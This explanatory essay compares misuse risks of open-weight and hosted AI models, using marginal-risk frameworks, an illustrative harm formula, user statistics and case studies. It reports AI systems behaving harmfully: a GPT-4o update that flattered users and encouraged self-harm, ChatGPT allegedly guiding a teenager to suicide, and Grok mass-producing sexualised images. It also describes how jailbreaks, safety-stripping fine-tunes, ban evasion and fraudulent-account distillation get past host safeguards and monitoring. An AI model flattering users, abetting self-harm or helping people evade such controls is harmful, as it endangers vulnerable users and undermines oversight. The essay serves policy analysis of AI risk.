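# Do aggregate and tail-risk objections to open AI models apply equally to hosted ones?

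## The objection to open release and the reply that hosted models share it

Some companies that build large AI models host them on their own servers and sell access. Others publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds to an input, so that anyone can download the model and run it. Critics of publication say that it puts capable tools in the hands of people who will misuse them, and that nobody can take the tools back. Defenders answer that people misuse hosted models too.

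Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Trump administration was debating how to respond to fast-improving Chinese open-weight models, and that dozens of technology companies signed a letter backing open weights. The case for restricting open models depends a good deal on whether defenders are right that hosted models share the same risks, because a harm that both kinds of release cause to the same degree is a poor reason to restrict only one of them.

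### Open-weight and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model, which many writers call "closed", is available only through its provider's app or programming interface (API), and the provider keeps the weights private. Many writers also call open-weight models "open source". This is usually wrong, because most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

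With a hosted model, every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can filter inputs and outputs, keep records, close an account, or quickly replace the model with a safer version. No provider has these controls over someone running downloaded weights at home. That person can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples, and this can remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

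Several arrangements lie between open release and hosting. A developer can stage a release, giving access to progressively wider groups and watching for problems at each step. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights were released only after outside security partners had evaluated it. A developer can also give weights only to vetted researchers. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through the API without handing over the weights.

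Companies other than the developer can serve an open-weight model from their own servers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that these companies, for example Together and Amazon Bedrock, know which models their customers run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. The monitoring matters most for the largest models, which need more computing power than most people own. An open-weight model served this way still differs from a hosted one, because a customer who dislikes the monitoring can run the same weights on a rented server.

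### Two objections to open release

The aggregate objection concerns expected harm summed over all users and uses, including harms that are individually small. For example, a model that writes persuasive phishing emails in the target's own language might help one swindler cheat one more victim a month, and nobody would restrict a technology over that. If tens of thousands of swindlers each keep a copy, the losses become large, and no provider sees the misuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, reported on open weights in 2024 under a presidential order. In the report's *Public Safety* chapter, NTIA judged that phishing and similar deception might be where open weights help cyberattackers most in the near term.

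The tail-risk objection concerns a rare event with very large losses, so the typical user hardly matters. A pandemic could start if just one of the millions of people who download a model used it to make a virus. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells hosted models, gave this example in a July 2026 statement on open weights. He worries that a capable model could let an attacker weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

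Assessments of the pandemic example have changed since the debate began. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave would-be weapon makers more help than they could already find on the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concedes that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by mid-2025, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. Open weights, it says, "come with no undo button", so a developer who waits for proof of harm will get it too late to act on it.

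### Marginal risk

Both objections need a baseline. Scammers wrote phishing emails long before language models existed, and biology textbooks are in libraries. So most people in this debate ask about marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models or tools.

The standard treatment is the 2024 framework of Kapoor and colleagues. It starts from five properties that set open models apart:

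- More people can get at them, since limits on who may download are hard to enforce.
- Users can customise them far more deeply.
- Users can run and adapt them locally, without sending data to the developer.
- The developer cannot rescind access. It can stop new downloads from the main sites, but existing copies stay where they are and people can pass them on.
- The developer does not see how people use the model, and so can hardly monitor or moderate that use.

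Several of these also produce the benefits. A hospital may want a local model because no patient data leaves the building. Irrevocable access and weak monitoring matter most for the comparison with hosted models, because a host can revoke access and monitor use, while the developer of an open model gives up those powers.

The framework then asks anyone who claims a risk to work through six steps, which phishing illustrates well enough:

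1. Identify the threat: who would send the emails, with what resources, and how.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much phishing goes on without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters, which can catch a suspicious email whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. Show evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add once the existing risk and defences are on the table.
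5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Hosted models come in at step 4, where the comparison can be with the world as it is or with a more restricted release, such as an API. Kapoor and colleagues insist that anyone making the API comparison must examine how good the host's safeguards are and not assume that closed releases are intrinsically safer. They cite research showing that API safeguards can fail.

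They applied the six steps to seven published misuse studies and found six of the analyses incomplete. This did not make the studies wrong, but it meant they could not show on their own that open models increase the risk. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated tools that find software vulnerabilities. Hosts can monitor use better, but security staff routinely look for vulnerabilities, and a host would struggle to tell them from attackers. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or a phone, whereas the developer of a closed model can enforce guardrails. They made these judgements in February 2024, and the one on vulnerabilities is especially dated because models have become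 much better at hacking. The contrast still shows that a host's advantage depends on the kind of misuse, particularly on whether the host can recognise it.

NTIA adopted the same approach but made the definition stricter. Under its *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater for powerful models with open weights than for similar models without them. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or weaker AI models. And it must come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights already in circulation. A risk that arises equally from open and closed models fails the first condition, so NTIA excludes it from the analysis.

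That does not make such a risk acceptable. NTIA says that the existence of equally unsafe systems is no reason to distribute an unsafe open model. When new models are compared with existing ones, the baseline can also rise over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each new release adds 5% to the total risk. Each increase looks small, but after fifteen releases the risk has doubled. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before comparing anything. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad risk management to approve an open release because it adds little risk beyond the developer's previous one. Companies also use different baselines. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some measure against human performance and others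 against something else.

### The parity reply

Once hosted models are the baseline, an answer to both objections suggests itself. Defenders of open weights tend to offer it in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Hosted services have large user bases, so small harms add up on them too.
2. People jailbreak hosted models: they find inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse.
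3. A hosted model could assist a rare catastrophe.
4. So the aggregate and tail-risk objections count equally against hosted deployment.

The best-known recent argument similar to this parity reply is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July industry letter that had more than 270 signatories by early August. The letter says that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that concentrating AI in a few of them creates single points of failure. The chipmaker Nvidia made the parity claim more directly in its announcement *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security*, which concedes that open models can be misused but says "those risks are not unique to open systems". An earlier defence, the late-2023 blog post *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, instead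 called the evidence for biological and cyber risks from open models overstated, while accepting that people had already used them to make vast amounts of abusive sexual imagery.

Amodei argues that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, rather than a ban, and would use the results to judge whether open models are riskier.

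Both sides have a financial interest. Axios observes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI make their money by selling access to models only they hold. These interests don't perfectly predict who signs what, since OpenAI and Google both signed the letter even though their models are mostly closed.

Premises 1 to 3 are hard to dispute. Bengio and colleagues find that safeguards against jailbreaks have improved but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Tse and colleagues add that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards through the fine-tuning services some hosts sell. Amodei's call to test closed models for biological risk would make little sense if hosted models could not contribute to a catastrophe. The problem is the inference from these premises to line 4.

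### What "equally" can mean

"Equally" can mean "as well" or "to the same degree". If it means "as well", line 4 is the claim that hosted models face the aggregate and tail-risk objections too, and the premises establish that. Critics who treat "it's behind an API" as settling the matter have no answer to this claim. Better-informed critics do not deny it. Nvidia wants misuse risks managed "wherever advanced AI is deployed", Amodei wants the same tests for everyone, and NTIA held that governments should manage the risks of both kinds of model, though perhaps by different means.

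If line 4 means "to the same degree", it does not follow, because the premises contain no quantities. A host that stops nine harmful requests in ten and a host that stops one in ten both have jailbroken models, so premise 2 is true of both. Premise 3 has the same gap, since two events can both be possible while one is a hundred times more likely. Premise 1 could even support the claim that hosting is worse, because a very popular hosted service with mediocre safeguards might do more total harm than an open-weight model that few people run. The three premises are compatible with open weights being worse than hosting, no different, or better.

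The industry letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. It does not claim that hosted models are equally risky. The signatories accept the critics' main point but disagree with them about how governments should respond.

Anyone defending parity of degree has to show that a host's extra powers achieve little in practice. In 2024, NTIA found that hosts have ways to counter jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, and that the same methods do not reliably work once weights are public, but it did not quantify the difference. It cited an estimate that removing the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 cost less than $200. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, however, it judged that the difference in risk between jailbreaking a future closed model and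 modifying an open one was unclear. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to collect evidence and keep the option of restricting some of them later.

More recent writers tend to accept that the difference is real but doubt that it is large. The framework by Tse and colleagues is notable because Z.AI, which develops and publishes the GLM models, co-wrote it. They grant that hosts can monitor use, limit its rate and revoke accounts, but call the contrast with open weights "less clean in practice". They still recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, rates the guardrails on hosted models as "modestly effective" and doubts that restricting open weights would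 stop misuse, since quite capable models are already in circulation and people with illicit aims will have no trouble getting them. On that view, a host's safeguards may work as designed and still do little to stop a determined expert, who can use another model.

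## Setting up the comparison: a simple model of harm with worked numbers

A short formula shows which quantities decide whether hosted models do as much harm as open ones:

expected harm = M × b × n × h

- M is the number of people who attempt misuse.
- b is the share of them who get past the model's refusals and filters.
- n is the average number of harmful uses each of those people completes before the host stops them, or before they have all they want.
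- h is the added, or marginal, harm per use, here in dollars.

The formula is an illustration. So are the numbers in the worked cases below, which come from no survey or incident record.

Defenders of the strong parity reply have to show that the product of the four terms is about the same for hosted and open models, though the individual terms can differ.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the risk of a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar formula and multiply the result by a factor for how the developer released the model. The factor is 2 for open weights, 1 for an ordinary public API, 0.45 to 0.60 for an API with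 safety filters, and 0.001 to 0.09 for an API open only to vetted customers. In their central estimate, open weights are about three and a half times as harmful as a filtered API. However, they say that the factors are unsourced assumptions, so this ratio is not evidence that open and hosted models differ in harm.

### Which control changes which term

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the controls a careful host might run. Its hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse, filters inputs and outputs, checks customers' identities and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains the model and the filters every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. The table sorts the main controls, along with rate limits and withdrawal, by the term they change.

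| Control | Term it changes | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | b | Comes with the weights, but users can remove it |
| Input and output filters | b | Users can switch them off |
| Patches for known jailbreaks | b, from the patch onwards | Old copies stay unpatched |
| Identity checks | M, and how easily a banned user returns | None on a private copy |
| Rate limits | n | None on a private copy |
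| Monitoring and bans | n | None on a private copy |
| Withdrawal | M, from the withdrawal onwards | Existing copies keep working |

The safeguards can also lower h a little, because a jailbreak may produce a worse answer than an unguarded model would give. Clymer and colleagues would therefore grade each jailbroken answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model gives without safeguards).

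The term b counts people, whereas many safeguard tests count attempts, and the two measures can give very different results. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and a user makes twenty, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 64%. But a host has good reason to review an account after nineteen blocked requests, so strong filters also make bans more likely. The formula is slightly unfair to hosts because it treats b and n as separate.

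Clymer and colleagues model the effect of safeguards as time lost by the attacker rather than as a fixed share. If a would-be attacker has forty days and loses ten of them to evading safeguards, the chance of success is the same as with thirty days and an unguarded model. This is more realistic for long projects, since some people will give up and others will only be slower. But it needs much more data, and they call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

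### How many uses a ban lets through

A real-time block stops a harmful answer before the user receives it, so its effect belongs in b. A ban comes after the host has noticed misuse, and by then the user has some of the answers.

Suppose the host detects each harmful use with probability d, independently of the others, and closes the account straight afterwards. The user wants k uses and cannot open another account. The first use always goes through. The second happens only if the host missed the first, which has probability 1 − d. The third happens only if the host missed both of the earlier ones, which has probability (1 − d)², and so on up to k. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of completed uses:

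n = 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)^(k − 1) = (1 − (1 − d)^k) / d

With d = 0.05, so that the host misses nineteen harmful uses in twenty, the results are as follows.

| Uses wanted (k) | Uses completed on average (n) | Share of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 80% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 2% |

However many uses the user wants, n cannot exceed 1/d, which is 20 here. Even poor detection therefore does a lot against someone who needs many uses. But no level of detection stops someone who needs only one, because even at d = 1, where the host catches every misuse, that person still gets the answer. Clymer and colleagues likewise say their kind of safety argument is difficult to make where a small number of requests can cause significant harm.

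The ban also has to keep the user out. If the user can open a second account that the host does not connect with the first, the expected number of completed uses out of 100 rises from about 20 to about 39. With five accounts it is about 83, and with unlimited accounts n returns to k.

People do return after bans. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) documents 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts in which a banned user came back under a new name. In an extreme case on an AI service, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Those accounts held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 each. Few swindlers have the resources of an AI company, so for most misusers n probably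 lies between the one-account figure and k.

Treating d as constant is also a simplification. A host may be unable to judge one odd request but easily recognise a hundred similar ones, in which case bans cut long campaigns shorter than the formula implies. Slow enforcement lets campaigns run longer than it implies, because every use between detection and the closing of the account goes through.

### Two worked cases

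Suppose 10,000 people try to misuse an open-weight model and 10,000 try to misuse a hosted one. Everyone using the open model gets past its safeguards (b = 1) and completes every harmful use they want (n = k). With the hosted model, 30% get past the safeguards (b = 0.3), the host detects 5% of harmful uses, and banned users can't regain access.

In the campaign case, which roughly describes phishing, each misuser wants 100 uses and each use adds $10 of harm. The open model's total is 10,000 × 1 × 100 × $10, or $10 million. The hosted total is 10,000 × 0.3 × 19.9 × $10, or about $0.6 million. Filters cut the total from $10 million to $3 million, and bans cut it to about $0.6 million. If banned users can return without limit, the hosted total returns to $3 million.

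In the single-use case, each misuser wants one answer and does $1,000 of harm with it. The open total is again $10 million. The hosted total is 10,000 × 0.3 × 1 × $1,000, or $3 million, and the filters account for the entire $7 million difference.

So far hosting is safer in both cases, though by very different margins. Now give the hosted service ten times as many misusers.

| | Open, 10,000 misusers | Hosted, 10,000 misusers | Hosted, 100,000 misusers |
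|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns (100 uses at $10) | $10 million | $0.6 million | $6 million |
| Single uses (1 use at $1,000) | $10 million | $3 million | $30 million |

For campaigns, the hosted service still does less harm than the open model, but for single uses it does three times as much. With these safeguards, the hosted total exceeds the open one once the host has about 17 times as many campaigners, or a little over three times as many single-use misusers. The defenders' point about large user bases can therefore refute the claim that hosting is always less harmful in total. The point is strongest for misuse that takes very few requests, where bans cannot help.

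Whether the larger total matters depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to know which of two existing products causes more harm should compare totals, and the popular hosted service may well be worse. A developer deciding whether to publish that hosted model's weights should instead compare the harm it causes before and after release. If the same 100,000 people went on misusing it after release, with b = 1 and no bans, harm from single uses would rise from $30 million to $100 million. This increase comes entirely from losing the host's controls, because the example holds the number of misusers fixed. In practice that number would change somewhat, since some people would lack the hardware to run a very large model and others would be drawn to it because nobody was watching.

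### How much depends on the inputs

Setting b = 1 for open models is harsh. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of release policies, assumes in its baseline case that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That number is also invented, but using it shows how sensitive the worked cases are to b. With b = 0.38, both of the open model's totals fall to $3.8 million. The hosted model's total would still be much lower for campaigns, at $0.6 million, but fairly close for single uses, at $3 million.

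The value of b will probably drift back up. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users need not remove the safeguards themselves, because a skilled team can do it once and publish the result for everyone else to download. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Deterrence then depends on whether a casual misuser bothers to look for such a copy, and on how well it works.

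Using a single average for b can also understate the harm from a hosted model. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 single-use misusers are amateurs who would each do $500 of harm, and 1,000 are experts who would each do $5,500. The average is still $1,000. If 25% of the amateurs and 75% of the experts get past the host's safeguards, the overall share is still 30%. But the hosted total is now $5.25 million, rather than the $3 million given by the simple averages, because the safeguards mostly stop the people who would do the least harm. This example is one reason to follow Zhang's recommendation in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) that developers write down whom they have in mind before they test a model, including the person's skill, money and time.

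Outsiders cannot look up M and d, and hosts have trouble measuring them too. A host knows how many misusers it caught, but to calculate d it would also need to know how much misuse it missed. Published case studies don't supply that figure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and novel and says they are not typical misuse.

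Experts disagree more about some terms than others. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate how AI would change each part of one attack scenario. The answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities, which can only lie between 0 and 1. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Estimates for rarer harms are no more precise. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker with advanced AI help, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%.

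Comparing the harm from the two kinds of model takes less information than forecasting it. If one harmful use does the same damage on either kind, h cancels out when one total is divided by the other, so we don't need to know whether a phishing email costs society $10 or $50. We need only the ratio of misusers, the two values of b, and the two values of n. The cancellation fails if the hosted model is more capable, since each harmful use of it may then do more damage. The ratio of misusers is needed in either case, and it is among the hardest of these numbers to find out.

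### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only harm, so a higher total for open weights does not by itself justify restricting them. It leaves out defensive uses, even though a model that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for the people who fix them. Anterola and colleagues also set this benefit to zero. They estimate that public API access to a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime. About 73% of that comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and common malware. If AI defences cancelled three quarters of this high-volume crime, the estimate would fall to $30.7 billion.

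Commey's model scores each release policy by adding up its benefits, then subtracting the expected harm and a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. It compares four policies: controlled hosted access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% and controlled access in 18.3%. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, and they are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower and 32.3% when they were wider. The assumed benefits of release affected the results at least as much as how quickly capable attackers could find a substitute. Someone could accept every figure in the worked cases above and still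 favour open release if they thought the benefits were large enough.

Expected harm also leaves out how the harm is spread. An expected loss of $10 million could come from 10,000 thefts of $1,000 each or from a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, so the chance of at least one catastrophe must be calculated separately.

Finally, the formula treats M as fixed, but misusers choose which model to use. Someone who knows that one model refuses and another does not will probably start with the one that does not, if it is capable enough. A host's safeguards can therefore lower its M as well as its b, which makes it harder to assume that a well-guarded service has ten times as many misusers. But some of the harm that the host appears to prevent will shift to the other model's side of the comparison. The effect is weaker for people who misuse whatever they already have open. A teenager who wants a cruel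 fake picture of a classmate may never compare safeguards, so a popular app will attract a lot of that misuse.

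## Counting users: harms that grow with the size of a service

The first premise of the parity reply, that hosted services have large user bases, is plainly true. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's audience at 1.2 billion people a week in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reported that this figure is monthly and had risen by 350 million in a year. The table takes its figures for the other large services from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

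| Service | Users | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | OpenAI |
| Gemini app | 1 billion a month (October 2026) | Alphabet |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | Meta |
| Claude | about 245 million a month (May 2026) | Sensor Tower, an outside estimate |
| Grok | 117 million a month (March 2026) | SpaceX, in a stock-market filing |

The rows are only roughly comparable. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one because it leaves out people who use a service only every few weeks. Companies also tend to report more users than outsiders estimate. In May 2026 Google claimed 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated 662 million. App figures miss people who use a model through another company's product. There must be many of them, since Rijo reports that Google's API handles nearly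 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute.

### Why downloads do not count users

For open-weight models, the nearest equivalent to a user count is a download count. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* went to press. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are 400 times that figure, but this ratio could overstate or understate the difference in reach because downloads don't measure how many people use a model.

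Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that a large model comes as many separate files, so the site counts only requests for certain "query files". By default this can be a small configuration file, according to a reply in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, and a request for information about the file counts even if the file is not downloaded. The thread was about all-time totals that had fallen from one day to the next, which a true running total cannot do. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns that download figures "are not deduplicated by user", so a company whose servers fetch a model every time they restart can add thousands of downloads without adding any users.

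Download counts can also understate use. A firm might download a model once and serve it to a million customers. The original's count also excludes copies that people share or get from other sites, and modified versions downloaded from a different page. So even the developer of an open-weight model does not know how many people use it or how many misuse it.

ChatGPT probably has far more users than any single open-weight model, but nobody can tell from public data whether it has 20 times as many or 2,000 times as many.

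### What a large audience does to the comparison

If a hosted service's safeguards and mix of users stay the same, doubling the number of users doubles the harm. The previous section's worked cases showed that a hosted service with enough extra misusers does more total harm than an open model, despite its filters and bans. We cannot tell from the user figures whether real services have that many misusers, because the figures count everyone, and people who want to do harm may prefer a model that nobody monitors.

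The comparison depends on how strong that preference is. Suppose a hosted service had 400 times as many users as an open model, and had the safeguards of the worked cases. It would do less harm than the open model through long campaigns, such as phishing, only if the open model's users were more than about 24 times as likely to be campaigners. For misuse that takes a single answer, they would have to be about 120 times as likely to be misusers. A 24-fold difference seems quite possible for professional criminals, who have reason to care about being watched. A 120-fold difference seems less plausible for people who act on impulse with whatever app they have open.

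The parity reply is strongest when nobody breaks any rules. Some people come to depend on a chatbot for company, and others tell it about a delusion and get agreement. The model doesn't refuse these users, so they need no jailbreak and give the host no reason to close their accounts. In the earlier formula, b is 1 and n has no limit, as with open weights. The main remaining difference is the number of people, and on that measure the big hosted services look much worse.

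A fault in a popular hosted model also reaches all its users at about the same time. This happened with the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Widely used open models have a slower version of the same problem. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few open base models, one flaw can appear in all of them.

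### What OpenAI found among its users

The best public evidence on harm from permitted use comes from a host. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so that share was about 1.2 million people. The audience has since grown to 1.2 billion, and the same share would now be about 1.8 million people a week.

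The company published the estimates together with the results of an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Good responses in hard test conversations, before and after | Estimated fall in poor responses in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% → 92% | 65% |
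| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% → 97% | about 80% |

The groups overlap, so the rows cannot be added up. In the second row, the results for responses cover mental health conversations more broadly.

The shares are also less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, those mistakes alone would put about 0.1% of users in the suicidal-planning group, two thirds of the reported figure. The detector also misses some people, which lowers the figure. OpenAI gives no error rates and says the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

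Many of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week who may be suicidal would have had the same thoughts without it, and some may have got help that they would not have looked for elsewhere, so the figure is not a count of people harmed. The marginal harm comes from bad replies. It can be grave in a single case, such as the one the Australian Psychological Society describes, in which a family alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. An outsider can't estimate the total harm because OpenAI published only the percentage by which the rate of bad replies in real conversations fell, not the rate itself. If a tenth of the 1.2 million had been getting a bad reply each week, a 65% fall would take the number from 120,000 to 42,000. If one in a hundred had, it would go from 12,000 to 4,200. Even on the lower assumption, thousands of bad replies a week to people who may be suicidal is a serious harm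 from a service working roughly as its owner intends.

### What the company could change

OpenAI had announced its plans in early September 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which follow its safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI also promised stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts. By the end of October, it had retrained the default model with help from more than 170 clinicians, widened access to crisis hotlines, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

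There are reasons to discount the reported improvement. OpenAI defined good behaviour, chose the tests and marked the results. It did bring in psychiatrists and psychologists, who reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm than from the older GPT-4o. But these clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All of these measures also cover only what the model wrote, so they don't show how users fared afterwards.

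Even so, the developer of an open-weight model could not have done most of this. It could have hired the same clinicians and trained a better version, but it never sees users' conversations, so it could not have counted those in distress, and it could not have moved them to the new version. Fixes to open weights reach only those who choose to adopt them, as Tse and colleagues note. This is a particular problem for emotional reliance because the people most attached to a chatbot's manner are probably the least likely to replace it with one that keeps encouraging them to see their friends.

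A business that serves an open-weight model to the public, for example in a companion app, can monitor and update its service much as OpenAI does. For permitted use, the important distinction is therefore often between a service with an attentive operator and a copy running on someone's own machine. Most ordinary people use services, so publishing weights need not leave many vulnerable users without an operator who can help them. But it does make more companies responsible for protecting those users, and some of these companies will have no clinicians and little interest in hiring them.

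A host's advantage also covers only the harms that it looks for. OpenAI had long tested new models on how they handled suicide and self-harm. It had also done some work on emotional reliance, but only in October 2025 did it add emotional reliance, psychosis and other emergencies that do not involve suicide to its standard tests. By then ChatGPT was nearly three years old and had 800 million weekly users. The previous version of GPT-5 had handled half of the hard test conversations about emotional reliance badly. If chatbots do slower damage, such as making students worse at writing, a host that has not defined the problem will not find it in its logs, and its users are no better protected than people running open weights.

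### Sexual images: open image models and Grok

Sexual images made without consent are different because the host knows what to look for. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, concedes that child sexual abuse material is the one clear win for closed models. Such material has no legitimate use, so a strict filter hinders honest customers very little. The host also doesn't have to guess what a customer intends, as it would with a question about software flaws, because the image itself is the harm.

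The evidence on open image models supports the same conclusion. Modified open-weight diffusion models, the type used in most image generators, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Offenders can fine-tune such a model at home, without any company seeing, and share the result.

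This shows which tools offenders prefer, but not how much less material they would make if developers stopped publishing image models. The effect might be small, since existing models would still work. Under NTIA's definition of marginal risk, the harm from those models does not count against a new release. A new release adds to the harm if it makes the images more realistic or easier to produce, or extends the abuse to video. This claim is narrower than Biderman's but still serious.

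However, hosting helps only if the host uses its controls. Elon Musk's company xAI ran its model Grok on its own servers and had all of a host's usual controls, yet in the winter of 2025 to 2026 Grok produced sexualised images on a mass scale.

The size of Grok's audience does not explain this, since its 117 million monthly users in March 2026 were about a tenth of the 1.1 billion that Sensor Tower estimated for ChatGPT two months later. What the model would draw mattered more. Convenience probably mattered too, because Grok is available inside X, Musk's social network, and many people who would never install an image model will type a request into an app they already use. For this kind of misuse, a permissive host can be worse than open weights because its safeguards are only slightly stronger and it is much easier to access.

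The episode does not disprove Biderman's claim, which is about child abuse material, a much narrower category than sexualised images. Comparing the number of pictures that investigators find from each source would not settle the question either. Pictures posted on a social network are easy to find and count, but those made on a private computer may never be found, so the comparison would make hosted models look worse than they are.

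The release factors of Anterola and colleagues give every hosted model of a certain type the same credit. This is a weakness in any method that does so, because a service can have excellent filters for questions about viruses and hardly any for pictures of women in their underwear. Each service would need a different factor for each kind of harm, based on tests of what it blocks. If a service does badly on the test for such pictures, a regulator can at least order the host to block them for every user. No company could carry out that order for an open model running on thousands of private computers.

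## Testing refusals and filters: what jailbreaks cost

Several groups have measured how well hosted models block harmful requests, mostly requests about weapons and hacking. Their results support the second premise of the parity reply, that people jailbreak hosted models too. But they also show that some hosted models take a few minutes to jailbreak while others take an expert most of a working day.

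### Refusals in the weights, filters on the server

Two of the controls described earlier determine whether a harmful request gets an answer. Refusal training changes the model's weights. Filters run separately on the host's servers, usually as smaller AI models that check each request and each answer.

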